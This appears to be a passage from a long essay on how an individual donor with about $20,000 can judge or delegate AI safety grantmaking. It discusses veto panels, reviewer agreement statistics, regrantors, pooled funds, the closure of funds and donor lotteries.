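Another commenter proposed a panel of three funders, chosen at random for each application. If all three thought the project harmful, the network wouldn't pass it on. With the same errors as before, this would stop 60% of projects worth −1 and only 0.4% of those worth +1. If two votes were enough, it would stop 93% of the harmful projects and 7% of the good ones. (He suggested sending split decisions to a second panel.)

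A random panel has no permanent gatekeeper, and nobody has to volunteer a criticism. However, three people must read every application, in a field where readers are scarce, and a rejected applicant can still go to donors outside the network. The same commenter also suggested a less demanding version, in which each funder who read an application would rate it anonymously and the network would withdraw the application if the ratings were bad enough. But an enthusiastic donor might read an application early and fund it before the others had rated it.

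### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a recent example of an organisation adding a check of this kind. Its evaluators use a method called the S-Process, which Lightcone Commons has also adopted. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how valuable further money would be. The evaluators then take turns giving money to whichever applicant they value most at that point.

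On this description, an evaluator who thinks a project is harmful can refuse to give it anything but can't cancel what a colleague gives, so one enthusiastic evaluator may be enough to get it funded. Manifund lists about $10.4 million of the fund's 2026 round, about a sixth of the money, under a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which judging by its name is an average of the evaluators' opinions. The rest followed individual tracks.

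The Survival and Flourishing Fund had intended its general track to be the largest in the round, with $10 million to $20 million and six recommenders. It had expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million through the separate Freedom Track, but that track's recommendations came to more than $31 million.

A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the process. It takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps arrange and can decline to arrange one, usually because it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefits. In September 2026, its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said some applications recommended by the evaluators had not gone through SFC. He also said the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". SFC said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame public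 debate about AI.

SFC had asked outside organisations for advice on the disputed cases. It invited organisations it trusted to review 30 to 35 proposed grants, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). They could give a positive or negative opinion on each grant, or abstain, and add comments. Nine organisations took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

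SFC first told its evaluators that the panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. It later called this a miscommunication, and Ashkie took responsibility for it. The panel's opinions were not binding, and SFC made the decisions.

The voting rule would have mattered a great deal. If nine organisations had each held a veto and judged projects as well as the funders in the earlier examples, a project worth +1 would have passed only 21% of the time. With a simple majority, it would have passed 99% of the time, and a project worth −1 would have passed less than 1% of the time. The panel acted as an adviser, which gave SFC more information but left a single organisation able to block a grant.

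The panel dealt with one of the problems raised in 2023. SFC usually tells its evaluators how many organisations were for and against a grant, but only its own staff and the people providing the money can see who said what, so an organisation can criticise an applicant without making an enemy. But SFC chose the panel's members from groups it had already worked with or recommended for funding, and it particularly wanted those active in the same area as the proposed grants. Such groups know the people and the work, but they may also be competing with the applicants for money or influence.

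SFC's description of the panel doesn't include how many recommended grants the panel refused or how the organisations voted on them, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevented harm or blocked good projects that happened to be controversial. By SFC's own account, the panel left evaluators and applicants waiting and unsure of the rules.

The check also came late, because more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already received a quick grant, which one person can approve. In October 2026, three days after announcing its recommendations, the fund withdrew one because of public statements by the intended recipient, a researcher. It could withhold the rest of the money, but it had already paid him a quick grant.

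An applicant refused by SFC can still seek funding elsewhere, for example from Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are among the funders of both. Because they paid for SFC's 2026 round, they were entitled to see what each organisation on its panel had said. A donor with $20,000 who received the same application would not be entitled to see those comments, and might not know that the panel had discussed the application.

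## Who is able to judge AI safety work

Even if the donor could read the SFC panel's comments, she would have to decide whether to believe them. Judging a proposal means deciding whether the problem matters, whether the method would help, whether this team can do it, whether it could do harm, and whether the price is fair.

Let *p* be the chance that the problem matters, *q* the chance that the method would help if it does, and *r* the chance that the team can carry it out. If *B* is the benefit when all three go well, *H* the expected harm and *C* the cost, the project's value per dollar is:

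*v* = (*p* × *q* × *r* × *B* − *H*) / *C*

If each of the three chances is 0.5, the project has a one in eight chance of delivering the benefit. A donor who puts each at 0.7 gets about one in three, so small errors in the same direction nearly triple her estimate. One very low number is enough to rule out a project, however high the others are. A non-specialist can therefore often find a sound reason to reject a project without having all five answers, which she would need to approve it.

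### Which questions an outsider can answer

In 2023 the researchers who later founded Timaeus asked for money to explore "developmental interpretability". They thought AI models learn partly in sudden jumps, which might explain how structure forms inside a model. Understanding that structure could help people notice when a model is not pursuing the goals they intended.

A non-specialist can follow this argument and ask what anyone would do differently if the project succeeded. This question puts her at less of a disadvantage than most of the others, because the answer depends largely on what she expects from AI, and specialists disagree about that too. But she may not know which other problems are more urgent, or whether companies will solve this one anyway.

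The method is much harder for a donor to judge. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson reviewed the Timaeus grant for Manifund and admitted that he wasn't well placed to say how likely the approach was to work, although he had come from the AI research institute Mila. He liked the project because it was new, the team had explained it in detail and had a solid six-month plan, and the result would matter if the idea was right. A donor could check most of these things herself, but a careful proposal can still be based on a mistake.

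Looking for signs of readiness can also favour the wrong projects. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two researchers who want to study AI news systems. One works on a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. The other works on a language with few speakers and might need a year just to make the research possible. If panels keep choosing the more feasible project, the less widely spoken language will remain neglected. A donor who insists on early results will similarly tend to pick established kinds of safety research over new ones. Short application forms add to the problem. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* acknowledges that they leave too little space for projects that are hard to describe briefly.

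A team's earlier papers and software are usually public, so a donor can see whether it finishes what it starts. Much of the other evidence about a team is private. Evan Hubinger, for example, was the main backer of the first Timaeus grant and had mentored Timaeus's leader, Jesse Hoogland. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021), a grantmaker's main worry about one professor was that he had very little experience hiring and managing research engineers. The grantmaker funded him anyway and helped him with both. Someone who had read only the professor's papers would probably not have thought to ask about his experience as a manager.

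A donor can look for possible harm by asking who else might use the results and for what, but she may not get an answer. Epoch AI received a $200,000 Manifund grant to try out a new test of AI models, but the public proposal contained very little information because the project was confidential. Richardson thought such tests might help companies train more capable models, but he didn't know who would own this one, so he couldn't tell whether it would.

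Budgets are easier to judge. When Abramovitch questioned the cost of an AI safety channel on TikTok, he asked how much good each dollar would do and how cheaply someone else could do the same work. He was unsure about the first question, but thought students or people in poorer countries could achieve four to five times as much for the money. The applicant disagreed, but anyone who has hired staff could make that argument. Budgets are harder to judge when most of the money is for computing power, because the donor has to know how large the experiments need to be.

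### Why experience teaches funders so little

AI safety funders can't count results the way a bed net charity can count malaria cases in the villages it serves, because the disaster they want to prevent has not happened. Even if it never happens, they won't know which grants helped.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the chance by 0.01 percentage points would score 100 micro-dooms. The same manager later concluded that estimating this correctly was so difficult that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guesses.

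Judging AI safety grants differs from judging start-up investments because an investor eventually finds out which companies made money. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, which also compares grantmaking to start-up investing, says its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's AI safety videos, when other funders were sceptical. The fund can count Miles's viewers, but it may still not know whether his videos made AI safer.

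Funders therefore look at results they can see sooner, such as papers, citations, jobs and later grants. These are more useful when the grant had a modest aim. The first Timaeus grant was meant to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing, and Richardson thinks the team's later papers showed that it was. But whether this research will prevent harm may remain unclear for many years, as it has for RLHF.

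### How far specialists agree

If feedback is poor, specialists may have had little chance to become good judges. One way to test their judgment without waiting for results is to give several of them the same proposal and see whether they agree.

In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues examined how much reviewers agreed about applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers, and several reviewers scored each application under the same instructions. Scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about how much a given number of weaknesses should lower the score. An applicant's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on its content.

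However, the reviewers had an unusually hard task. All 25 applications had eventually won NIH money, some only after revision, so the reviewers were choosing among good proposals. Elena Erosheva and colleagues showed in 2021 that agreement can drop to zero in such a group even when reviewers agree well overall. Across the full range of applications to the NIH and another organisation, from hopeless to excellent, they found agreement above 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

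The AI conference NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewers by sending some papers to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and each again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

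The 2014 figures imply that a paper accepted by one committee had about a 43% chance of being accepted by the other, while a rejected paper had about a 17% chance. An acceptance was therefore some evidence of quality, but a rejection was far from proof that a paper was bad. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran that experiment, later found that reviewers' scores did not predict which of the accepted papers other researchers would cite most.

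AI safety proposals are probably harder to judge than conference papers, which already contain their results. But grantmakers can phone an applicant, and they often know things that are not in the application. There are also fewer grantmakers than conference reviewers, and many of them know each other, so they may agree because they share the same mistakes. As with papers, specialists probably can separate strong proposals from weak ones but become unreliable near the funding bar, where most of the disputed decisions fall.

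Adding reviewers helps with this. If the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation of *c*, the average of *n* reviewers' scores should correlate with the average of another *n* by:

*n* × *c* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

The scores of Scott Alexander's five biology evaluators had a correlation of 0.55, which gives their average score a reliability of 0.86. If the correlation between two reviewers were only 0.2, the average of five would have a reliability of 0.56. Both figures assume that reviewers score separately. In the same mock NIH panels, Pier and colleagues found that discussion made scores more similar within each panel but increased the differences between panels, so reviewers who have talked to each other can look more reliable than they are.

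Some scientists would decide close cases by lottery. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues that a lottery among proposals above a quality threshold saves time, and that luck has always played a part in science funding. A lottery does little harm if those proposals are about equally good. But if one of them is worth a hundred of the others, even a weak ability to recognise it is valuable. Someone would also still have to remove harmful projects before the draw.

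### Three reviewers and 581 applications

The three reviewers of the grantmaking.ai round in July 2026 faced this problem with $1 million to give. They were Abramovitch, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Gavin Leech, who co-founded the consultancy Arb Research. According to Manifund, the round screened out 143 of the 581 applications, endorsed 91 and funded 33. If no application was both screened out and endorsed, the other 347 passed screening but were not endorsed.

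Its organisers planned to announce the last decisions fifteen days after the priority deadline. If the three reviewers had split the 438 remaining applications and spent half an hour on each, they would have needed 73 hours apiece, with no time left for second opinions or phone calls.

When the round was announced, one reader worried that reviewers would be swayed by the first few comments or by famous names, and suggested collecting their opinions privately first. The organisers said they had considered hiding reviewers' comments from one another but decided against it for this round. As a result, nobody can tell from the 91 endorsements how often the reviewers would have agreed without seeing each other's reviews.

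Even unreliable reviewers can be useful when there are so many applications. If the projects' values follow a bell curve, perfect reviewers who chose the best 33 of 581 would get projects about 2 standard deviations better than average. Reviewers whose scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with the projects' true value would still get half that improvement. An outsider whose guesses had a correlation of only 0.15, like Alexander's with his biologists' ratings, would get less than a sixth of it. The 0.5 is invented, because nobody knows how well grantmakers' scores match true value.

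The organisers published a retrospective on 14 August, about two weeks after the final decisions were due. That was long enough to learn about the application process but not about the projects. The grantees agreed to post public updates every quarter, which may provide more evidence. The organisers had many ideas for the future but needed time to settle their plans, and they had not announced a second round by 1 November.

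### How past grants turned out

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, used public information to follow up 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. Eleven had gone at least as well as expected and six had gone worse. He found too little information to judge the remaining six, so the success rate was between 48% and 74%, depending on how those went. He judged projects against what people had expected of them, so a success might still have done little about AI risk.

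Follow-ups like this are rare. A manager at another effective altruism fund said that his team had little time to do them and would probably not publish the results, because doing so would reveal which grantees the fund considered successful. Someone who reviewed an older grants programme described its record as mixed, with some grants that looked exciting and others that raised concerns or lacked the information needed to judge them.

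Manifund has published more than most. It gives budgets to "regrantors", who can spend the money on projects of their choice. Richardson especially liked three of their grants: the first Timaeus grant, $37,000 for the newsletter ChinaTalk and $9,000 for an overview of AI safety research. He thought three others suited the programme less well: the Epoch grant; $100,000 for the French group SaferAI, which he feared was growing too fast; and $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks directed to a project of his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. Richardson said he had low confidence in these judgments.

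People who knew these projects well disagreed with Richardson. Neel Nanda, who had helped fund the overview, was less enthusiastic about it than Richardson. Adam Gleave still supported his grant to SaferAI. Hendrycks pointed out that his project had launched only a couple of weeks earlier.

In 2026 Manifund made a bolder claim about Timaeus, treating the original $143,000 as if it had bought shares in a start-up and using the later $160 million grant to Resolution to estimate what those shares would now be worth. By its estimate, the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting programme had cost so far. Manifund argued that because most of the value in this kind of giving comes from a few big successes, looking at a few of them can prove that the programme is worthwhile.

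That can be true if the failures only wasted money. But that $7.6 million covers the programme's cost only if Manifund's grants get at least 68% of the credit for it. Hoogland says Manifund's money let his team, Timaeus, start months earlier and probably helped it raise more, but Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. A value based on Coefficient's grant measures what Coefficient thought of the project, so it can't confirm that Coefficient was right.

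The successes also come from a large pool, since Manifund lists 331 regrants to 201 projects. If 2% of early projects do extremely well whoever funds them, regrantors with no skill would fund about four of these on average. To show skill, Manifund would have to compare its choices with similar projects that its regrantors turned down. The same goes for Lightcone Commons, which offers donors evaluators "with strong track records". A donor could reasonably ask for a list of each evaluator's grants, including the ones that failed.

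### The argument for written scoring rules

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argued in June 2025 that AI safety grantmakers lacked the experience and procedures to choose well. He had a stake in the argument, because several of these funders had refused to support his organisation, which had run out of money.

He looked through the public profiles of staff at five large funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody on their AI safety teams who had worked as a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement. One Longview employee had a decade of such experience at the Carnegie Corporation, but worked on nuclear security.

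Green-Lowe had spent five years helping American counties choose which homelessness services to fund. Every application received a score under written rules. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised, up to 3 for getting its clients health insurance and up to 2 for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored anything that wasn't measurable, and the final scores were public.

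Open Philanthropy, by contrast, told him in its refusal email that it doubted his group's "political aptitudes" and that the group didn't meet an especially high standard for lobbying organisations. The email contained no scores, and he could connect it with only about half of the six criteria Open Philanthropy had published. He wanted to know how many meetings with officials or changes to bills would have been enough.

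Green-Lowe sent a draft to the five funders before publishing it. Several people corrected details, but by his account none of the corrections affected his main point. One grantmaker had told him that explicit targets would encourage groups to maximize the numbers, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe answered that a fund could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total score if it gave a reason.

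A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any good fund had formal criteria, which is too strong a claim because the NIH and many foundations use them. He also said that his fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. This is a better objection to formal criteria, since different principles can catch different mistakes. The managers scored applications from −5 to +5, but had no shared rules for choosing the scores. They approved applications with an average above a threshold, which had been between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9.

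The NIH study weakens Green-Lowe's case somewhat, because its reviewers shared instructions and a scale and still disagreed. A county can also count the results of homelessness services, but a rule for AI policy groups would mostly have to count activities, and a group could hold many good meetings without making anyone safer. Still, written rules would let applicants see what a funder values and let others notice if it valued the wrong things. Green-Lowe's evidence about grantmakers' backgrounds shows they may lack useful skills, but he didn't show that experienced outsiders would have chosen better projects.

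Green-Lowe, himself an advocate, also argued that if grantmakers can't estimate a project's value even roughly, they should fund every plausible project in the best category, which he believed was advocacy. But deciding that advocacy is better than research is also a judgment about value, and it depends on the same missing feedback.

### How non-specialists cope

Abramovitch, a former poker player and chemistry PhD student, often judges the person more than the idea. He believes that very smart people with good values and the right incentives are a better bet than a good starting idea, and that he is a very good judge of people. He once talked for about 45 minutes with a researcher who wanted to isolate a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons from the rest of its abilities. He was so impressed that he gave her project the rest of his Manifund balance, about $24,000. Before other grants,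 he talked to applicants for an hour or two.

This worked well at least once, according to his public notes. In 2023 he gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, who sent him monthly updates and later led work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Another grantee he trusted still hadn't started several months later because she needed more money to make the project viable. He praised her honesty and remained confident in her.

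Informal conversations may be a weaker way to judge applicants than donors realize. In a 2022 review of research on hiring, Paul Sackett and colleagues found that unstructured interviews predicted job performance with a correlation of about 0.19, compared with about 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions. Running a research project differs from most jobs, but a donor who talks to several applicants loses nothing by asking them all the same questions and scoring the answers before comparing them.

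References can provide technical knowledge that the donor lacks. Abramovitch put his remaining budget into a study of how people respond to different ways of presenting effective altruism. He didn't know the researchers, but someone he trusted preferred the study to another project he was considering. He listed his reliance on second-hand knowledge among his reservations. A recommendation is worth more when the person giving it has worked with the applicant and gains nothing from the grant. Two recommendations are worth little more than one if both people heard about the project from the same friend.

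Published reasoning helps if it includes reasons for doubt. Later donors can see from the 2021 note about the professor that they should check whether he managed to hire and supervise engineers. Richardson praised SaferAI for a useful account of how its project might fail. A donor can write a similar note before she gives and set a date to reread it, so that she can't later pretend she expected whatever happened.

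She could also hire an analyst. Green-Lowe estimated that an experienced one could write criteria and run a small grant round in three months for about $50,000. If a well-chosen grant did twice as much good as the donor's alternative, he thought this could start to make sense for a total budget of $100,000. At that size she would only break even, because half her money would go to the analyst. With $20,000, she would need other donors to share the cost.

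Even professional evaluators can't investigate every application in depth. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) wrote that he had worked well beyond the required hours for the Survival and Flourishing Fund but could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. *ACX Grants Results 2025* reports that Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications and again refused some great ideas because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. Zvi advises people to do research in proportion to what the gift means to them, and not to let the need for research stop them from giving a small amount.

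### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has brought people together to work on AI safety projects since 2017 and has struggled to raise money for much of that time. A former participant who writes The Field Building Blog thought the camp had an excellent record and tried to work out why donors hesitated.

Donors hesitated largely because the camp was hard to judge. It hosted both technical research and campaigns to pause AI, so a donor who valued only one of them couldn't easily fund just that one. Most of its projects were unlikely to produce much, and the case for funding it depended on the few that did. It asked for anything between $15,000 and $300,000, with stipends making up most of the difference. Many people also misunderstood its strategy, including the blogger, who got several things wrong in an early draft despite having taken part in the camp.

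The organisers replied that they didn't want participants to split into factions competing for money, and that they spent at least half their time on work that served the whole camp. They also said they had limited one round of $1,000 stipends to 42 people from poorer countries. The blogger wanted stricter standards for project leaders, to attract better-known researchers. An organiser replied that such researchers could find help elsewhere, and that the camp existed to start worthwhile projects that otherwise wouldn't happen.

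None of this proves that the camp deserved the money, and one commenter thought it would be easy to fund if different people ran it. But most of the difficulties the blogger listed would make even a very good programme hard to assess in a weekend.

The blogger also guessed that Open Philanthropy couldn't risk being associated with one of the organisers, who had taken controversial public positions. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp replied that its leaders' involvement in protests had played no part in the decision. The blogger knew the camp well but misread the refusal because the funder hadn't published its reasons.

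Other donors also seem to have counted the camp's lack of funding against it. The blogger had talked to dozens of people who thought the camp was great but thought somewhat less of it because they couldn't understand why it lacked funding. When donors are influenced by earlier refusals in this way, ten refusals may rest on a single look at the camp's work. A donor who wanted to know more could read Arb Research's assessment of the camp's impact, or ask someone who had turned the camp down what they had looked at.

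## Ways of handing the decision to someone else

A donor who can't judge a project in two weekends can let someone else choose, which may take only a few minutes. AISafety.com, a website that guides newcomers into the field, arranged its *Donation guide* (2025) by how much time the donor has. People giving up to $1,000 with less than an hour could give to a fund, such as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), or enter a donor lottery, in which one entrant wins the right to direct everyone's money. With up to 50 hours, they could also back a project they already believed in, or let someone they trusted choose. Someone making AI safety a major focus might consider funding her own work on the problem.

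The guide dates from June 2025, and its advice for busy donors is out of date. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had already run its last donor lottery. By November 2026 the ARM Fund still hadn't announced any grants on its website, though it had put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. The table shows the main routes at that time, using the thresholds Manifund listed for Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

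| Route | Who picks the projects | Who can use it | Other terms | Open with $20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (adviser) | Staff suggest, donor decides | Donors of over $250,000 a year | Expanding its work for large donors | No |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser) | Staff suggest, donor decides | Donors of at least $1 million a year | Designs a giving plan for each donor | No |
| Longview's private funds | Longview's staff | Donors of over $100,000 | Reports go only to donors | No |
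| Lightcone Commons (shared round) | Evaluators the donor chooses | Donors with a real chance of giving $50,000 in the round | 5% on top of grants; next round closes in mid-December | Not alone |
| Manifund's regrantors | One named person | Anyone | Asks large donors for an extra 5% | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | The fund's staff | Anyone | First report due by the end of 2026 | Yes |
| Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund | Funds that Giving What We Can selects | Anyone | Much of the money waits until 2027 | Yes |
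| Copying another funder's grant | The first funder | Anyone | No fee | Yes |
| Donor lottery | The winner | Nobody at present | Giving What We Can ran its last in January 2025 | Only if friends run one |

### Advisers and shared rounds

An adviser suits a donor who wants the final say, because the adviser's staff propose grants and the donor accepts or refuses them. Before a grant is paid, Longview Philanthropy, one such adviser, checks how the recipient is governed, whether it is properly registered and whether any big changes are coming. Recipients also agree to answer questions later.

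The donor learns a good deal this way, but not everything. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, examined a fund that Longview ran for small donors. He found that Longview's explanations to donors generally covered fewer considerations than its staff had weighed. The fund also said openly that many of its grants would go to projects that Longview's richer clients, or other funders, would otherwise have paid for. An adviser with many clients can easily direct one client's money to a project that another client would have funded.

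At Lightcone Commons, the donor decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. Funders who want to make the same grant split it in proportion to their budgets. If one has $900,000 to give, another has $100,000, and both want a project to get $50,000, the first pays $45,000 and the second pays $5,000.

She can read the applications and almost all the evaluations before she commits any money. Oliver Habryka, who founded the platform, suggests that a new funder set aside about 10 hours to choose evaluators, or 50 to choose projects herself. A donor with two free weekends has time to choose evaluators but probably not projects. The size of her gift is a problem, because Habryka asks for a real chance of giving $50,000 in the round, and Zvi, one of the evaluators, has said the platform is open to anyone giving $100,000 or more this year. If two friends each had as much to give as she does,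 she could ask to take part with them.

On $20,000 of grants, the fee would add $1,000. Two fifths of the fee goes to the evaluators, so they earn more when funders give more on their advice, whether or not the advice is good. The wait is also longer than at Manifund. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and by 1 November Lightcone Commons had published no results, although at least one recipient had heard back. Funders then have two months to pay. Habryka hopes to hold a round every month from early 2027.

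### Regrantors

Through Manifund, a donor can let someone she trusts, called a regrantor, choose which projects to fund. In the 2025 programme, each regrantor received a budget of at least $100,000 and could promise a grant without asking a committee. Money could reach a project within a week, according to Manifund. A donor can add to one regrantor's budget, nominate someone new or let Manifund divide her gift. Manifund designed the programme for people giving $50,000 or more a year, but smaller donors can use it too.

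Manifund wants its regrantors to look for small projects among people they know, partly because its donors don't want to replace money that Coefficient would have given. Larger funders often ignore grants this small. Longview, for instance, rarely considers anything under $200,000, which is one reason one of its staff also became a Manifund regrantor.

Of the routes open to a small donor, Manifund discloses the most. It publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's explanation, so projects that need secrecy have to find funding elsewhere.

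The main danger is that one person's mistake is enough to get a harmful project funded. Manifund can veto a grant but strongly defers to its regrantors. It also lets them fund their own projects, though it looks at those more closely. A donor may also not share every regrantor's aims. The first ten chosen for 2025 included Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work. A donor who thinks Mechanize is dangerous can back a different regrantor, but she has to read the list to know that Besiroglu is on it.

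### The Long-Term Future Fund

Giving to a pooled fund takes the least work, because the donor pays once and leaves the rest to the managers. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund and now runs the Transformative AI Fund, argues that managers hear about small, unpublicized projects, while people giving alone tend to find the groups that least need more money. It accepts that a few well-connected donors may do better on their own.

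The Long-Term Future Fund had these advantages for years, but a donor who gave to it in early 2024 and then stopped paying attention would have missed major changes. The fund's giving fell from about $5 million or $6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. Its last report explaining its grants ended with March 2024, so donors could look up later grants in a database but couldn't read why the managers had made them. The database also ran late, and for 2026 it showed $0.69 million when EA Funds' own chart showed $1.52 million.

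When the managers closed the fund in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, enough for roughly three years of grants at the 2025 pace.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one manager explained why the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was closing, while warning that the other managers might disagree with parts of the explanation. The fund had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. The manager thought that full-time grantmakers rarely understand any one area well enough to back an unpopular idea with confidence. But the managers' other work had come to seem more valuable than making small grants. Habryka, for example, started Lightcone Commons while managing the fund. There were also many more funders than in 2017, so the managers felt less needed.

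The legal reason should worry donors more. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund, bore the legal risk when it paid individuals, companies or groups whose work came close to policy. The manager was often most enthusiastic about these grants, but they took a disproportionate amount of time. The manager thought CEA's caution was reasonable, and gradually began to take its constraints into account when choosing which grants to consider. But a donor who chose the fund for its managers' judgment was missing some of the grants they most wanted to make, and couldn't have known this from a list of the grants they made.

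The managers kept about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, to be given mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million, approximately, went to start the Transformative AI Fund, whose staff the original donors had not chosen. Lightcone Commons waived its fees on the transfer to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that personal ties were a bigger problem than fees, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving the money.

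The managers also retired the fund's name because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. I think they were right, so the Transformative AI Fund has to build its own record. Its head, Lowe Lundin, has relevant experience from leading AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds' donation page, *Transformative AI Fund*, describes a full-time team that sees thousands of applications and tracks their outcomes, but a fund this new can't have tracked many outcomes yet.

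On 1 November, nearly three months after the launch, none of the fund's grants were public. It may still have made some, because EA Funds hadn't yet published third-quarter grants for any of its funds. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports and asked people to judge the fund by them, which a donor can do by waiting until January.

### Who checks the funds

Giving What We Can has tried to check funds on donors' behalf by evaluating the evaluators. In 2023 it spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. For Longview's small-donor fund, Townsend read internal procedures and at least part of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations. He saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded, so he learned little about how it rejects projects.

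He also disclosed a conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had started that fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it, and written its publicity, which it stopped doing only partway through the evaluation. His team had little specialist knowledge, and he noted that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm.

Giving What We Can recommended both Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. It thought the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process and plenty of use for more money, but should record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster. It found no good reason to prefer one fund over the other and knew of no clearly better option. That is a lower standard than reliably finding the most cost-effective opportunities, which is how Giving What We Can described its test until outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could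 claim to do that.

The verdict then stood for almost three years. Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund continued to rely on the two funds, even when one slowed to 20 grants a year. Giving What We Can reported in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) that its research team amounted to about one full-time person, which helps explain why nobody had re-evaluated the funds.

Longview then closed its fund too. The fund had granted over $3.5 million in four years and had more than 2,000 donors, which works out to roughly $1,750 per donor. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* notice explains that a public fund needs sustained attention and that Longview is better at advising major donors. Longview referred its small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which had been passing money to Longview's fund.

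As a result, Giving What We Can doesn't currently recommend any AI safety fund open to small donors. It approached eight evaluators in 2026, but only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was available and ready, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It lists the Transformative AI Fund on its website but hasn't evaluated it, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027.

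The Risks and Resilience Fund still takes donations. Some of the money given since October 2026 may go to a nuclear weapons policy fund if it passes evaluation, and the rest will wait for the 2027 evaluations. If no fund passes in 2027, Giving What We Can's researchers expect to choose grants themselves with advice from specialists. The Risks and Resilience Fund is a reasonable choice for donors who want a careful answer and don't mind waiting, but it is less suitable for those who care only about AI.

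### Copying another funder

A donor can also look up what a large funder has supported and give to the same group. The search is free and takes an afternoon, and she learns whatever the funder has published. But the funder may already have given the group all the money it thought useful.

She would also still have to choose among the grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended grants to 114 organisations, and $20,000 split equally among them would come to about $175 each. The list can also change after it is announced. The fund's recommended total fell by about $1.4 million in the first two weeks, so it makes sense to wait a few weeks before copying it. A group with a matching pledge is a better choice than one picked at random, because her gift may release more money.

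### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery gives small donors a chance to direct a large sum. EA Funds' *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season* gives the example of someone who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pot. She has a 1% chance of deciding where the whole pot goes, so on average she still directs $1,000. The advantage is that she needs to do careful research only if she wins.

Let *d* be her gift, *D* the pot and *c* the cost of proper research, with her time valued in dollars. Research lets her do *m* times as much good per dollar as she would without it. If she researches her own gift, its value after subtracting her time is:

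*m* × *d* − *c*

If she enters the lottery and does the research only when she wins, the expected value is:

(*d* / *D*) × (*m* × *D* − *c*) = *m* × *d* − (*d* / *D*) × *c*

Suppose she puts $20,000 into a $200,000 pot. Research would take her 100 hours, which she values at $50 each, and would make her giving 20% better. If she researches her own gift, its value minus her time is $24,000 − $5,000 = $19,000, which is less than the $20,000 she could give without research. In the lottery, she does the research only if she wins, which is a one-in-ten chance, so the expected value is $24,000 − $500 = $23,500. Research has to improve her own gift by more than 25% to be worth her time, but in the lottery it only has to improve the giving by more than 2.5%.

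If a donor puts $20,000 into a $200,000 lottery, there is a nine in ten chance that somebody else will direct her money, perhaps towards a cause she thinks useless. But she has a one in ten chance of directing the whole $200,000, so on average she directs as much money as she put in. With $200,000, she could also approach funders and platforms that turn away $20,000, if the lottery's rules allowed it.

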